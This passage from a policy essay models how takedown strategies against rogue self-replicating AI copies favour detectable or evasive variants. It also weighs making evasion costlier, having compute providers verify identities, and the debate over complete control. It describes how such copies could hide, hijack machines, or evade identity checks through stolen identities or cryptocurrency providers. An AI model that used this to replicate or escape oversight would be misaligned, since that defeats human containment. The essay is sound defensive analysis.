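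Switching takedown on and off could help the copies multiply. Cadotte gives an example in which a population dies out under either of two sets of rules but doubles every generation when the rules alternate. This could happen if one takedown regime let only copies on rented machines reproduce, each leaving two offspring on hijacked machines, and the other let only copies on hijacked machines reproduce, each leaving two on rented ones. Under either regime alone, the offspring couldn't reproduce. If the regimes alternated each generation, every generation could. Real takedowns are unlikely to match the copies' generations so exactly, but defenders would need to test the whole schedule of pauses, not just each phase.

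Hansen and colleagues mention that long containment might have the benefit of favouring sensitive cells that compete especially well and so better restrain resistant ones. A similar effect among rogue copies would also have a drawback, since a copy that is good at holding a host against rivals may also be hard for defenders to remove.

The main proposals for AI favour prevention or removal. Müller and colleagues want complete control of reproduction, Boudry wants well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones, and Cadotte wants developers to build in limits on copying before release. These proposals are all compatible with a short delay while defenders map a network and prepare to strike everywhere at once, because the delay doesn't depend on competition between copies.

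### Making hiding dearer and hosts scarcer

The model has two thresholds for *c*, one for hosts with plenty of room and one for full hosts. Both fall when the gap between the takedown rates, *d*₁ − *d*₂, narrows. Restrained takedown narrows the gap by lowering *d*₁, which lets detectable copies multiply. Defenders can also narrow it by raising *d*₂, which removes more copies.

Under the light takedown in the earlier example, the thresholds are 0.13 and 0.30. If defenders found evasive copies 80 per cent as fast as detectable ones, instead of 10 per cent, the thresholds would fall to 0.03 and 0.07. Evasive copies with the 15 per cent overhead measured on an older GPU would then lose to detectable ones however crowded the hosts were. If defenders found both variants equally fast, any overhead from evasion would favour detectable copies.

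Some measures remove copies without anyone having to find them. Wiping and reinstalling each machine every 25 days on average would add 0.04 a day to turnover for both variants. Under strong takedown, evasive copies with room to grow would then shrink by about 1 per cent a day instead of growing by 3 per cent. Owners would also have to fix the flaw that let the copy in, or it could return.

Fixing flaws reduces the number of hosts too. In the model, halving the capacity, *K*, halves the population that evasive copies can eventually reach but doesn't slow their growth while they are few. In practice, having fewer hosts would slow copies that have to search for them. If finding a vulnerable machine took twice as long and this halved the copying rate, each evasive copy with room to grow would make 0.0277 new copies a day. Losses to strong takedown and turnover would be 0.025 per copy a day,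 so the number of evasive copies would double in about 250 days instead of 23.

Higher running costs would hurt evasive copies more than detectable ones. The copy in an earlier example earned $100 a day and spent $80 on running itself and $5 on hiding, so its evasion cost, *c*, was 0.25. If running costs rose to $90, a detectable copy would save $10 a day and an evasive one $5, which would raise *c* to 0.5. At $95, the evasive copy would have nothing left and could no longer afford to reproduce, although the detectable one could.

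Companies that rent out computers could raise costs in this way by verifying their customers' identities. They would turn away copies that had no legal identity, whether or not those copies hid well. The copies would then have to pay an accomplice, use a stolen identity or go to a provider that didn't check, and any of these could cost more. The checks wouldn't affect copies on hijacked machines. They would also miss copies that rented from the growing number of providers that accept cryptocurrency, if those providers didn't ask who was paying. Incomplete checks would favour copies that could get around them, so the value of the checks depends on how much computing power they leave uncovered.

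Monitoring at the companies that run advanced models for others might do more. It would raise *d*₂ for copies that relied on those models, and probably *c* for copies that stopped using them. Bollinger and colleagues rate its feasibility as medium, but it requires providers and independent monitors to share data. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues were still recommending such sharing, and they knew of no institution that combined network, financial and public evidence for this purpose.

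Measures that slow evasive copies are useful whatever else defenders do. Hansen and colleagues find the same for infections, where any added treatment that hinders resistant microbes' growth or ability to compete delays failure, whether doctors treat the infection aggressively or try to contain it. They warn that microbes may also evolve resistance to the added treatment.

### Choosing without knowing the answers

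The table compares the policies under different assumptions about the rogue population.

| Situation | Remove every copy found | Spare detectable copies | Make hiding dearer or hosts scarcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasive copies yet | May end the outbreak | Gives evasive copies time to arise | Slows the outbreak |
| Evasive copies exist but don't compete with detectable ones | Reduces harm without helping evasive copies | No benefit | Slows evasive copies |
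| The variants compete, and hiding costs little or soon will | Releases evasive copies | Delays them if hosts are nearly full | Scarcer hosts help, but a higher evasion cost may not last |
| The variants compete, and hiding stays costly | Releases evasive copies, which spread slowly | May shrink their number if hosts stay nearly full | May eliminate them when combined with takedown |

Sparing detectable copies helps only in the last two situations, and only if the hosts are nearly full. Defenders would probably not know which situation they were in, and the possible mistakes are not equally bad. If they removed detectable copies that would have been useful competitors, evasive copies would spread sooner, though from a smaller outbreak. If they spared copies that didn't compete, they would allow months of harm and more opportunities for evasion to arise without gaining anything. Hansen and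 colleagues similarly warn doctors that containment can make things worse even when aggressive treatment is likely to fail.

The better default is therefore to remove detectable copies and also use measures that slow every copy. Justifying an exception would require evidence from the rogue population itself, such as evasive copies growing faster on networks that defenders had cleared of detectable copies than on similar networks they hadn't yet reached.

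### Complete control or a tolerable arms race

Müller and colleagues would prefer to avoid the need for takedown. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and this control must be "absolute and complete". In their July reply, they argue that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

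Perfect control has rarely succeeded in biology. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's essay, notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. Boudry expects a long arms race that neither side wins permanently. He thinks feral AI would threaten human survival only if it improved itself so fast that it won before anyone could respond, which he considers very implausible. He points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey.

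The comparison with parasites is weaker than it looks. A parasite that kills every host dies too, but rogue copies would live on machines, and Müller and colleagues expect them to compete with people for shared resources. Boudry himself mentions an exception closer to that case, the large animals that early humans drove to extinction. But he expects domesticated AI to compete with feral AI in a way that those animals never competed with humans.

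In Cadotte's model, an arms race is tolerable only if each unauthorised copy leaves fewer than one successor on average. If that average, *b*, is below 1, each new arrival adds a total of 1/(1 − *b*) copies over all generations, counting itself. That is 2 copies if *b* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 50 if it is 0.98. Defenders can therefore keep the population small with imperfect control, both by preventing releases and by removing copies faster. But if takedown favours a variant for which *b* is above 1, preventing further releases no longer ends the outbreak, because that variant can keep growing without them.

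Boudry's expectation depends on defenders keeping *b* below 1 for the most evasive variant, or getting it back below 1 soon after each new form of evasion appears. If rogue copies could redesign themselves faster than defenders could respond, prevention would have to be the main defense, as Müller and colleagues want. Both sides already support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh want regulators to have a reproducible way of judging when a system is evolvable enough to need such controls. A reasonable first step would be to measure *b* for open and hidden stand-ins on a sealed network under realistic takedown.
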